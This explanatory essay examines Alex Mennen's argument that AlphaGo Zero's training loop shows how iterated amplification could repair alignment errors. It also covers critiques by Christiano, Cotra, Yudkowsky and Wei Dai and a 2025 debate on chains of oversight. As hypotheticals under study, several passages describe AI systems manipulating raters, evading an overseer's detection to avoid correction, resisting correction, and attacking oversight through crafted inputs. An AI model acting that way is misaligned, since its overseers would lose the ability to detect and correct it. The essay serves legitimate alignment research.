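# Alex Mennen on AlphaGo Zero and iterated distillation and amplification: capability versus alignment

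## How AlphaGo Zero learns, and the alignment proposal compared with it

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go, announced by the AI company DeepMind in October 2017. It learned by playing against itself, without any records of human play, and after three days of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, is a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for building AI systems that are far more capable than people but still helpful to the people they serve. Both use the same two steps. In amplification, a slow procedure calls a fast model many times to reach better decisions than one call would give. In distillation, the model learns to imitate those decisions. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Christiano (2017) pointed out the similarity in *AlphaGo Zero and capability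 amplification* one day after DeepMind's announcement, and writers have often used Go to explain IDA since.

Alex Mennen (2018) took up a difficulty with the comparison in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. People usually rate a Go program on a single scale, from weak play to strong play, but a general-purpose AI needs two. Its capability is how good it is at bringing about whatever it aims at, and its alignment is whether it is trying to do what its users want. In Go the aligned aim is just to win, which is so obvious that people tend to overlook it. Mennen argued that the comparison can cover alignment too, under a weaker condition than the usual account of IDA requires.

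### The training loop

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 had learned partly from a database of games between strong human players. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the database at 160,000 games. AlphaGo Zero starts with only the rules and a neural network with random weights, so its first games are close to random.

The network takes a board position *s* and has two outputs. The policy, *p*, gives each move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value, *v*, is a number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win) that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

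To choose a move the program does not simply play the policy's favourite. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play down the tree of continuations explored so far and adds one new position at the end. The network's value for that position then counts towards the score of every move along the line. At each branching, the simulation takes the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

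w_a / n_a + C · p_a · √n / (1 + n_a)

Here n_a is the number of earlier simulations that took move *a*, w_a is the sum of the values they returned, *n* is the number of visits to the position, p_a is the policy's probability for the move, and C is a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. After the simulations, the share that took each move gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually a much better guide to play than *p*.

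The program plays both sides in this way, drawing each move from π, until both players pass and the rules decide the winner. It stores every position of the game together with the search's π for that position and the final result *z*, which is +1 for the side that won and −1 for the side that lost. Then comes the retraining, which adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss as small as possible. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use the same formula for AlphaZero, the successor program that also plays chess and shogi:

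l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result *v* and the actual result *z*. The second term multiplies the logarithm of the network's probability for each move by the search's probability for that move, adds up the products (indicated by the raised T) and reverses the sign. For a given π, this term is smallest when *p* equals π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and the constant *c* sets how heavily large weights are penalised. This penalty makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

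Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 0.1, and the search spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target for that move is then 0.6, and training raises the policy's probability towards it. If the player who made the move loses, training also lowers the value of the position, even if the search rated it highly. The policy target, π, therefore comes from the program's own search, which uses its own network, while the value target, *z*, is the result of the game under the rules of Go.

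Each round took 25,000 games, and the program played 4.9 million games over three days, or roughly 200 rounds. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that it then beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A better policy steers the search towards better moves, and a better value estimate lets the search evaluate them more accurately, so the next π is stronger than the last and the network can improve again by imitating it.

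This method was not guaranteed to work, and other groups have had trouble reproducing the result. Plaat lists what kept the training stable: random noise at the start of each search so that every move could be tried, training examples drawn from the last 500,000 games rather than just the newest, and very small adjustments to the weights. DeepMind's team also let a new network take over the self-play only if it beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. That safeguard may have mattered less than it seems to, because Silver and colleagues dropped it for AlphaZero and updated one network continually, and AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

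### IDA and the personal assistant

Unlike a game, most useful work has no clear winner that a few lines of code can identify, and IDA is meant to address this problem. In *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, habryka (2018) shared a summary of the scheme by Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, on the forum LessWrong in March 2018. Cotra starts from a trade-off between two ways to train a system. Developers can reward it for the results it achieves, and it may then find strategies that no human would have found. But the reward only approximates what people want, and even when it is almost right, the strategy that scores best could be disastrous. Alternatively, developers can train the system to copy a human expert closely, which is much safer but leaves it about as able as the expert.

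IDA is an attempt to exceed human ability using only the safer sort of training. Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model, A[0], to write emails, schedule meetings and follow instructions in plain English as H would. (Cotra assumes much better imitation learning than existed at the time.) A[0] has no skills that H lacks, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. So H asks one copy when the client's team should hold its regular meeting, gives another the client's lunch order and a third the client's budget, and combines the answers. Cotra calls this arrangement of one human and many copies Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H or A[0] alone.

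The arrangement now takes H's place as overseer, meaning the one whose judgments train the next model. A new model, A[1], learns to reproduce its decisions quickly. H then works with copies of A[1], that bigger arrangement trains A[2], and so on. The whole scheme fits in one line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The hope for alignment depends on both amplification and distillation. In amplification, a human directs copies of A[0], each of which behaves as a human assistant would, so the group should still be working for the client. In distillation, if the training is narrow enough that it adds no behaviour of its own, A[1] should learn the group's aims as well as its skill.

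Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into an algorithm for answering questions. A human breaks a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the human uses those answers to answer the original question. The result becomes a training example for the model. A second model learns to imitate the human's part, to save the human's time. At first the model's answers are nonsense, so the human can answer only easy questions. The model learns to answer these, and the human can then use its answers to tackle slightly harder questions. Ideally, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

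OpenAI tested iterated amplification on five small computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. It learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers did. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program broke up the questions and no human took part, so the experiment leaves open whether people can do this for real work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the research, described the idea as "in its very early stages".

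### How the parts correspond

| | AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network, with outputs *p* and *v* | The assistant, A |
| Amplification | Tree search, with *p* and *v* as guides | A human who divides a task among copies of A and combines the results |
| Distillation | Training *p* towards π and *v* towards *z* | Training the next A to imitate the human and the copies |
| Standard from outside the loop | The rules of Go, which settle the winner | None beyond the human's own judgment |

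The first and third rows match well. The second match is looser, since tree search is a fixed algorithm that anyone can inspect, while amplification in IDA is whatever a person manages to do with the help of AI assistants. The last row has a gap because IDA has no external objective, which Christiano and colleagues name as the key difference between their method and this family of game-playing programs. In IDA, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the human divides questions and combines answers.

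### What Christiano claimed in October 2017

Christiano's post called AlphaGo Zero "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that tracks what people care about. Christiano instead described AlphaGo Zero as repeating an improvement step (tree search) until it converges on a fixed point, which is a model that the loop no longer changes. In Go, this would be a network whose policy already equals the π that the search would produce from it. If someone could find an improvement step that makes a model more capable and keeps it aligned, the same loop would produce a model that is both very powerful and aligned.

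This argument depends mostly on the claim that each pass through the loop "keeps it aligned", and much less on the fixed point. The argument is by induction. If the first model is aligned and each pass preserves alignment, then every later model is aligned, including the one where the loop settles. Convergence alone would not guarantee this, because a model that kept bad aims through every round could also be a fixed point. Christiano therefore requires the starting model to be close enough to aligned already, that is, it must in some sense "want" to be aligned. AlphaGo Zero started from a random network and did not need a good starting point.

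Christiano also did not think that the improvement step from Go would be suitable elsewhere. He wrote that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", but did not explain why. The reason is presumably the one behind Cotra's trade-off. Search finds whatever scores highest, and in Go the score is exactly what the players want. If the score is instead something like users' reported satisfaction, an example from Christiano and colleagues, a strong enough optimiser may end up keeping up false appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings. Christiano's alternative was to let the model "think longer" by calling it many times on the parts of a question or on a set of working notes. He wrote that this "might" make a well-meaning model both smarter and more aligned, and he treated the design of such a step as an open but tractable research problem.

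In *fig's shortform*, a later reader, the forum user fig, points out two mistakes in the post's account of AlphaGo Zero. The first is in a passage where *p* and *v* seem to come from a preliminary stage of supervised learning (training on given correct answers), with the search added afterward. The first AlphaGo had such a stage, but AlphaGo Zero did not. As fig notes, the first AlphaGo also used search only in live play, not during learning, so it lacks the feature that interested Christiano. The objection to the wording is fair, but the comparison still holds. Christiano's next sentences correctly describe the loop, in which the policy is trained to match a search that keeps getting stronger, and each retraining step does fit the network to stored targets much as supervised learning would.

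The second mistake concerns rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end to see who wins. Christiano counted a rollout as part of the amplification step, but AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't use rollouts. It stops at a new position and relies on *v*. This correction changes where the true result enters the loop. With rollouts, every search would use wins and losses from simulated games. Without them, the search works mostly from the network's own estimates, and the real result enters afterwards, when the self-play game ends and *z* becomes a training target. The search still corresponds to amplification, but any role the search has in keeping AlphaGo Zero on course depends on a value estimate that only finished games can correct.

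### Cotra's conditions

Christiano's short argument treats improvement as a single step, but each round of the loop has two, distillation and amplification, and either can introduce a fault. Cotra's summary therefore sets three conditions. First, distillation must robustly preserve alignment. Given an aligned overseer, training must produce a fast model that acts as the overseer would have acted, without picking up a misaligned aim or losing something the overseer values. Second, amplification must also robustly preserve alignment, so that many calls to an aligned model never form a system that pursues something else. Third, at least some people must be able to keep amplifying without reaching a limit. This assumes that a person above some threshold of general ability could solve any solvable problem, given enough time, memory and assistants of similar intelligence.

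Cotra presents these as necessary but probably not sufficient, and calls IDA a template with two slots that nobody yet knew how to fill. The summary also leaves open whether the training would be affordable compared with that of rival AI projects.

Cotra needs a word as strong as "robustly" because even a small risk per round adds up over many rounds. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a lasting flaw in the model's aims, and every later model copied it, the chance of having no such flaw after 200 rounds would be 0.99^200, or about 13%. AlphaGo Zero went through about that many rounds in three days. This calculation assumes that later rounds never fix earlier flaws, an assumption Mennen drops.

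## What Mennen's post argues

Mennen wrote the post in one day, 10 July 2018, when everyone at a summer programme on AI alignment was free to write up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The post is dated 11 July because it went up at about one in the morning, Universal Time. Pace (2019) later collected the day's 28 posts as *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*. Pace calls the programme the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it the AI Summer Fellows Program and dates it 27 June to 14 July. A second notice from CHAI (2018) lists Mennen among the MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns that August.

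The post has four paragraphs and no experiments or formulas. Wei Dai's objections to IDA are separate texts and play no part in it.

### Two imaginary Go programs

Mennen starts with two Go programs that fail for different reasons. The first is aligned but weak. Its behaviour is best modelled as an attempt to win, but it still loses to moderately skilled opponents. The second is capable but misaligned, because it is very good at steering games toward an outcome other than its own victory.

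Mennen describes how to make the second program by combining a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily with Monte Carlo tree search, which steers the game toward the positions the network rates highly. If the network gave high values to positions with many black stones in the top left corner, for example, the search would find clever ways to fill that corner, many moves ahead and against an opponent's resistance. The program would lose the game, even though its search could be exactly as good as AlphaGo Zero's.

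### The argument

AlphaGo Zero can come to resemble the second program to some extent. Its network will sometimes overrate a bad position, and the search then steers toward it. If the network underrates a good position, the search avoids it.

But Mennen points out that the program also corrects these mistakes as it looks ahead, because its ratings of the later positions differ from its rating of the earlier one. With made-up numbers, suppose the network rates a position at +0.8 but rates the positions that follow at about −0.2, all from the same player's point of view. The first simulation to reach the position returns +0.8. If 99 more pass through it and return −0.2 on average, the mean falls to (0.8 − 99 × 0.2) / 100 = −0.19. The search would probably have turned to other moves well before that. This only works if the network rates the later positions more accurately than the earlier one,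 which is plausible in Go because positions near the end of a game are easier to judge.

Mennen concludes that the search stage raises both capability and alignment. Retraining the policy should lower both, since the policy only approximates what the search found. Yet the program got much stronger over many rounds, so the search must raise both by more than retraining lowers them.

Mennen leaves out that the search does not change the network's weights, so a position the network overrates stays overrated until the next retraining. Mennen is right that retraining the policy loses something, but retraining also makes the lasting repairs to the value output. AlphaGo Zero therefore doesn't divide neatly into separate stages of repair and damage.

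Mennen then recommends the same balance for IDA. Amplification would increase capability because it uses more computing power, and alignment because a human oversees it. Distillation would reduce both because it copies the amplified system imperfectly. Lossless distillation may be impossible, but Mennen thinks developers don't need it, as long as they make sure that the next amplification will correct any alignment problems distillation causes.

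### Repair instead of preservation

This requirement is weaker than Cotra's conditions, under which distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment. Wei Dai generalized the stricter requirement in *A general model of safety-oriented AI development*. In Dai's model, a team of people and AI systems develops a new AI, adds it to the team and repeats the process. Safety depends on some set of properties that the process maintains by induction. IDA is one case of this model. Dai developed the model after finding IDA hard to argue against, because any technique or property that looked flawed could be replaced with another.

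A commenter objected that with a team of people and AIs, most such properties would be "soft" and likely to drift over many rounds. A reply agreed and added that it might be impossible to find a property that is both good enough and provable. An inductive argument fails at the first bad round, so it can't tolerate this drift. Under Mennen's condition, a bad round can be harmless if the next amplification undoes the damage. Mennen's only stated reason for expecting this in IDA is that a human overseer is present, and the post does not explain how the overseer would find the damage.

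### Is a wrong value a wrong goal?

The post drew one comment. Rohin Shah summarised the post in the *Alignment Newsletter* of 16 July 2018 without adding an opinion. Shah's summary treats the value network as the program's goals, so an incorrect value is a case of misalignment. In this account, the search corrects the value using wins and losses, which correspond to the human in IDA. This goes slightly further than Mennen, who mentions only the mismatch with later positions as the source of the correction.

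Neither Mennen nor Shah considers whether an incorrect value could be a wrong belief instead of a wrong goal, so the argument that follows is not theirs. The value output predicts who will win. A human player who overrates a position and plays toward it is mistaken about Go but still wants to win. On this view, AlphaGo Zero had the right aim from the start, because its trainers built that aim into the results it learned from, and training mostly removed false beliefs.

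One way to tell a belief from a goal is to look at the response to new evidence. A player with a false belief about how to win will change course, while a player who just wants black stones in the corner will carry on. Over the whole of training, AlphaGo Zero behaves like the first player. After enough losses from a position it overrates, it stops heading there. But its weights are fixed during a single game, so it will head for that position no matter how often it lost from there the day before, and a false belief produces the same moves as a wrong goal.

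Mennen's definition of alignment avoids part of this difficulty because it depends only on which model best fits the program's behaviour. The program is still best modelled as trying to win and sometimes blundering if the network makes a few scattered errors, but not if the values are wrong nearly everywhere.

The distinction between false beliefs and wrong aims matters more for IDA than for AlphaGo Zero. A false belief gives an AI assistant no reason to resist correction, but a wrong aim might, if the assistant is capable enough to foresee that its overseer would change it. AlphaGo Zero can't resist because it only outputs moves and has no knowledge of its own training. Its success is good evidence that a loop can repair errors of judgment, but much weaker evidence that a loop can repair aims.

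### Can a win rate show that alignment rose?

Mennen infers from the program's success that both capability and alignment increased. Because a win rate is a single number that depends on both, this premise also needs a test, which again goes beyond the post. Mennen's two imaginary programs might have the same win rate.

Suppose a program plays to win in 80% of its games. It wins half of those and loses all the others, so its win rate is 40%. After another round of training, it plays to win in only 70% of its games but wins 80% of those, so its win rate rises to 56%. Anyone who looked only at the win rate would see progress and miss the fall in alignment.

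AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against a strong opponent, so it must have been playing to win in nearly all of them. At the start of its training, its play was hardly directed at winning. Alignment in Mennen's sense must therefore have risen between the first round and the last, at least in the kinds of positions that came up. The win rate isn't enough to determine whether it rose in every round, or how much of the rise came from the search.

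A better measure for that purpose would be the squared difference between predicted and actual results, which is already part of the training loss. Researchers could track it from round to round, separately from playing strength. It would still mix wrong values with ordinary uncertainty, since nobody can reliably predict the winner from a close position.

### The arithmetic of repair

Mennen gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the condition. Suppose each distillation adds 4 points of misalignment and each amplification then halves the total. A model that starts at 0 has 2 points after the first round, 3 after the second and 3.5 after the third, and the level approaches 4. After that, each distillation raises it to about 8 and each amplification brings it back to about 4.

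In general, if distillation adds *d* points and amplification then removes a fraction *r* of the total, a level of *m* becomes (1 − r)(m + d) after the next round. Over many rounds, the level approaches d(1 − r)/r, regardless of where it started. For example, a model that began at 20 would fall to 12, 8, 6 and 5 and also end up near 4. The inductive argument, by contrast, needs an aligned model to start with.

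Now suppose that 1 of the 4 points is of a kind that the overseer cannot see, so that amplification removes none of it.

| Round | All 4 points visible | Visible part, if 1 point is hidden | Hidden part | Total with the hidden part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 13.0 |

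After ten rounds the hidden part has reached 10, and it keeps growing by one point per round. The overseer would see only the visible part, which levels off at 3 and looks like a success. If amplification removed just 10% of the hidden part each round, it would never go above 9. The outcome depends mostly on whether there is any type of damage that amplification doesn't repair at all, which is close to how Mennen states the condition.

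The illustration's assumption that amplification removes a fixed share of the misalignment is optimistic. An overseer with limited time might remove at most a fixed amount, say 3 points a round. Since distillation adds 4 points a round, the total would then grow without limit, even though every point was visible. Misalignment would also keep rising if each new model introduced more problems than the last.

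Amplification can also add errors. If a decision combines the answers to ten questions, each answer might have an independent 1% chance of being harmful. If one harmful answer spoils the decision, the risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Christiano had recognized this problem in 2016 and proposed that several copies of the model discuss each decision and vote on it. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority fails in about 0.03% of cases. But copies of one model are likely to share its flaws, and voting doesn't correct a flaw they all have.

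### The 2025 exchange about surviving each step

Seven years later, a debate on LessWrong centred on much the same question. On 18 September 2025, joshc (2025) replied in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In joshc's view, people can align an AI about as capable as they are, which then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so nobody has to align an AI vastly more intelligent than themselves.

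The first AI need not be fully trustworthy. It might follow instructions reliably only on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, and one such task could be building a system that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks. joshc calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to stronger alignment. This is more optimistic than Mennen's condition, which only requires each amplification to undo the latest damage.

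The forum user Vaniver replied that the first step assumes a solution to alignment, and that oversight depends on a sharp overseer, which is missing. Vaniver recalled an early experiment in training from human feedback, in which a simulated hand only appeared to hold a ball and the graders could not tell the difference. People could be fooled in the same way by arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

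joshc answered that the question of whether one AI is aligned reduces to whether the slightly weaker AI that trained it was aligned, and so on back to a system that people can check. In the discussion under *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critic replied that it reduces "with some loss". If alignment has, say, a 98% chance of surviving each step, the chance for the whole chain follows by multiplication. Over 50 steps it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The critic added that the chain needs an aligned system to begin with, and that people shouldn't mistake a system that is not yet dangerous for an aligned one.

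Like the earlier figure of 13% for 200 rounds, this calculation assumes that a misaligned model never has an aligned successor. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of having one. With the same 2% risk of failure at each step, the chance that the current model is aligned settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. So most of the gap between the pessimistic and optimistic figures comes from the assumption about whether alignment can be restored, and much less from the 98% chance of preserving it at each step.

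Repair also requires that people can still act after a failure. A bad round only makes AlphaGo Zero lose some games against itself. Another commenter in the 2025 thread quoted the argument that nobody can learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error, so the first critical attempt with powerful systems has to succeed. If a single misaligned model could do irreversible harm, the 36% would be the more relevant figure, even if later models would have been better.

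The critic also doubted that success at one level carries over to the next. An overseer that has learned not to invent facts is a better overseer, but this hardly helps it deal with the next problem, such as flattery. Another comment compared the situation to computer security, where programmers keep fixing holes while new features open others. In the illustration, distillation would add more points as the models became more capable, and the total would not settle.

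joshc's answer was that the effort available for oversight grows along with the models' abilities. Many 12-month agents could work together to grade one 24-month agent. They could also set it forecasting questions about past events and keep the answers to themselves, which would let them check work that they could not have done.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds in chains of this kind, where weaker systems oversee stronger ones over several levels. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 out of 11. The success rate is even lower for stronger systems, so the chance of surviving a step probably depends on the step's size and is unlikely to stay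 at 98% throughout.

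## Whether a human overseer can do what the result of a game does

Mennen says the search repairs AlphaGo Zero's mistakes. But the lasting repairs happen in retraining, when the value output moves towards the results of finished games, and Mennen counts retraining as the lossy step. A wider definition of amplification removes most of this conflict. Christiano described amplification in Go as tree search plus playing on to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero has no separate rollouts, but it plays every self-play game to the end, with a full search before each move. If the whole game counts as amplification, the winner is part of its output, and retraining copies that output imperfectly into the network, as Mennen's account requires.

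Under either definition, the repair ultimately depends on finished games, where the rules of Go decide who won and the network can't distort the result. In IDA, the human overseer's judgment would have to serve the same purpose.

### A judge that nobody can fool

In *Prize for probable problems* (March 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that IDA was doomed. One commenter concluded that a fixed calculation plays the part of the human, H, in AlphaZero. It takes any board, in full, and returns the state of the game without error or uncertainty. The network neither helps with the calculation nor determines its input.

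A human overseer in IDA has none of these advantages. People make mistakes, see only part of a large task, and depend on the model's answers to their subquestions. A flaw in the model can therefore distort the human judgment meant to catch it. The commenter wondered how much of AlphaZero's stability comes from H being independent of the network, and suggested changing the program so that H still favours winning but depends on the network, then seeing whether the program's behaviour becomes strange or unstable.

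Charlie Steiner similarly argued in 2019, in the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, that someone eventually wins the game however far the search looks ahead, and that this keeps the network grounded in reality. Steiner later acknowledged misunderstanding what amplification does in IDA, but the point about winning doesn't depend on that mistake. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for doing experiments.

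Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether IDA doesn't also have an anchor, since the chain of subquestions must end with a human who answers without the model's help. Steiner agreed that this holds for collecting training data. But a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play random moves, and a model that answers questions has no such signal. The human at the end of the chain can ensure that the smallest questions get sensible answers, but this doesn't show whether someone higher up asked the right questions or combined the answers well. The result of a game, by contrast, reflects everything that happened in it.

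### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a harsher conclusion in a March 2018 critique of IDA, to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo stays aimed at winning because its search ends in a precise, formal test of success. He then described a system without such a test.

Suppose a recurrent network, which feeds its own internal state back into itself, plays slightly better Go the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200 steps, trains a network to jump to the resulting state, and so on. If the original stops improving at some point, this procedure can't take it any further, though a naive designer might expect a superb player that still tries to win, because the original did. Nothing outside the network indicates whether its moves are getting better or worse, so the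 copying only brings it more quickly to the state it would have reached anyway.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an unlimited time. He didn't think this was a strong objection because he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. So the disagreement is partly about human reasoning. If many people who check and build on each other's work tend to find their own errors, IDA has a kind of internal correction, though a much less certain one than the rules of Go provide.

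Yudkowsky accepted some of this for a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. But as Yudkowsky understood the plan, each simulated person would work for at most a day, because training needs too many examples for anyone to spend a month on each. He argued that a person who learns algebra in that day can't tell whether the organisation as a whole is using advanced mathematics for good or ill, and that good intentions only help with things the person understands. Christiano granted that well-meaning people can jointly carry out a harmful computation, but argued that harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures. He saw the task as combining people and models without creating those pressures, and wanted to test on concrete problems whether this is possible.

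The critique is also relevant to Mennen's claim that distillation needn't be lossless, because the effect depends on what is lost. Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. But if the only guarantee is that a human can't tell the copy from the original, the copy might have any bad property that humans can't detect, and an unaided human overseer couldn't fix it.

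Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either. He proposed making the overseer smarter than the model it trains and giving it some access to the model's internal workings, so that it could recognise harmful side effects that the model's outputs don't reveal. He called this informed oversight. It is a possible mechanism, whereas Mennen only notes that a human is present. Christiano also wanted separate methods to make models reliable in unusual situations, and said that he would largely give up hope for the scheme if he were convinced that either was impossible.

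### Wei Dai's dilemma

An overseer also needs to know what counts as damage. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (April 2018), Wei Dai argued that the precautions meant to protect the human in IDA could remove this knowledge.

Corrigibility, in Dai's rough definition, means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. IDA relies on the human having some notion of corrigibility and on amplification preserving it. Dai then assumes that people can't fully put this notion into words. A good translator, for example, knows far more about two languages than anyone could write down as rules, and can use this knowledge only when given sentences in context. Being helpful similarly involves an understanding of the user, a sense of what the request really means, and a judgment about how to balance the request against the user's morals and the user's control.

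The trouble comes from splitting tasks. Christiano wanted to break them into small pieces partly for security, since a long, complicated input might contain something that manipulates or confuses the person reading it. But people who each translate one word can't use what they know about sentences. Similarly, people who see only fragments of a request can't use most of what they know about being helpful. Christiano had already accepted a loss of ability and called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries. Dai expected such an overseer to take requests too literally and miss when a sentence has two meanings.

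Larger pieces would preserve more of the human's knowledge, but they could also corrupt the human, and the model would then learn from the corrupted judgments. Dai considered having the amplified system learn about language and helpfulness from books, recordings and questions to other people. But the same choice between small and large pieces arises with those people, and it is unclear why anyone would use amplification when ordinary machine learning could use the same sources directly. Dai saw no clear way for an AI to learn corrigibility safely.

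This is a serious problem for Mennen's condition, because an overseer who must repair the model has to understand the damage without being harmed by it. The rules of Go face no such risk, since no arrangement of stones can corrupt how they determine the winner.

### Incompetence and incorrigibility

Christiano replied that Dai was asking for too much. Dai's example was an AI that is told to make money and breaks into the user's bank undetected, unaware that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this incompetence, and said the AI would be incorrigible if it avoided detection *because* the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened people's usual ways of noticing and responding to problems. Both require an AI to work actively against correction, so Christiano thought it more realistic to rule them out than to rule out every misunderstanding.

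Amplification could still introduce such behaviour by accident. In Christiano's example, a user requests toast. Nobody in the system should ask only for the fastest way to make it, because the fastest plan might include stopping the user from interfering. They should also ask for the advantages and drawbacks of each method. Asking which behaviour is best according to a description of the user's values is risky for the same reason, since the description may be wrong and the user may want to change it.

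Christiano conceded that a small "core" of reasoning, made of people who see only small inputs, could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He hoped that as the core grew, it would never work against correction and would get better at understanding the user. Dai asked what use the core would be until it understood the user better, if it could do only literal-minded tasks. Dai also objected that people who follow detailed instructions on tiny inputs are little more than "human transistors", so developers might as well write the algorithm as a program. Christiano answered that amplification could make a very slow algorithm fast enough to be useful, and that even people with small inputs can do much more than hand-written code.

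Dai later admitted he had seriously misunderstood Christiano's use of "corrigibility" and added a note to the post. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" and said he had no simple definition to offer. His distinction makes the overseer's job smaller, because the overseer no longer has to catch every mistake. But the two kinds of failure may look the same from outside, so to classify an undetected break-in, the overseer must find out why the AI did it.

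Christiano, replying to Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), agreed that the concept of corrigibility had "definitely not been pinned down yet" and that nobody had a training method they believed would ensure it. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* calls "corrigible to the user" misleading, since the AI would also have to satisfy its developer and perhaps government agencies, and might not let the user change most things about it.

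### The basin of attraction

Christiano had explained his optimism a year before the exchange with Dai, in *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). He argued that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of the overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would like that idea to improve. It would therefore help to correct itself and try to build successors closer to what the overseer wants. Christiano called the range of systems that behave like this a "broad basin of attraction". He compared their development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to the side does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

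The same post applies this to amplification. A combined system's values may drift as it grows, but the system will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility. So Christiano was already relying on errors being corrected thirteen months before Mennen's post, even though Cotra's summary of IDA requires each step to preserve alignment. In Christiano's version, each step must preserve the system's willingness to accept correction, but other errors can occur and be corrected later.

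Mennen's condition is that the amplified system, with its human overseer, must undo the damage from distillation. In Christiano's account, the model itself also helps, which would make the overseer's work much easier. But a model helps only while it remains in the basin, and a distillation step that goes badly wrong can push it out.

In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, each distillation added 4 points of misalignment, and the total settled into a cycle between 4 and 8. Suppose the model accepts correction only below 10 points. The loop could run safely for a thousand rounds, but if one unlucky distillation then added 7 points instead of 4, the total would reach 11, repair would stop, and the next two rounds would bring it to 15 and 19. The rules of Go have no such limit. They determine the winner as accurately in a random network's games as in a champion's, which is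 why AlphaGo Zero could start from random play.

Christiano acknowledged part of this weakness. He wrote that "learned corrigibility is not itself an adequate protection against failures of robustness/reliability", meaning cases where a trained model behaves badly on inputs unlike those it has seen. Distillation is likely to cause such failures, among others. For them he relied on other tools, including searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. The basin is thus a reason to expect that small errors won't accumulate, but it protects much less against a sudden failure in an unfamiliar situation.

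### The prize and Langlois's objection

Christiano awarded Dai $5,000, half of the prize money, for the post on corrigibility and the surrounding discussion. Eric Langlois received $3,000 and the forum user William_S received $2,000.

Langlois's winning argument was that the whole system might still be open to attack even if no single person in it sees enough to be manipulated. Langlois compared this to a known method of breaking into computers, in which the attacker adds no new code but strings together harmless fragments of the existing program to do something harmful. A system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run almost any computation, so a suitable input could combine its harmless parts in the same way. Langlois credited William Saunders with the further point that small inputs may also make it harder for the system to notice an attack. Protecting each person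 could then make the whole system less secure, which makes Dai's dilemma worse.

Mennen expected amplification to raise alignment because a human oversees it. A second point in Langlois's comment, not the one that won the prize, contradicts this more directly. Langlois thought that IDA could provide modest gains in capability with a small loss of alignment, but that larger gains would bring larger losses. People in the system would be tempted to consider many actions, asking what each one leads to and how good that outcome is. That is a search, and it fails if the human misjudges some outcomes, because it will tend to find those. AlphaGo Zero's search has the same weakness, but finished games eventually expose the misjudged positions.

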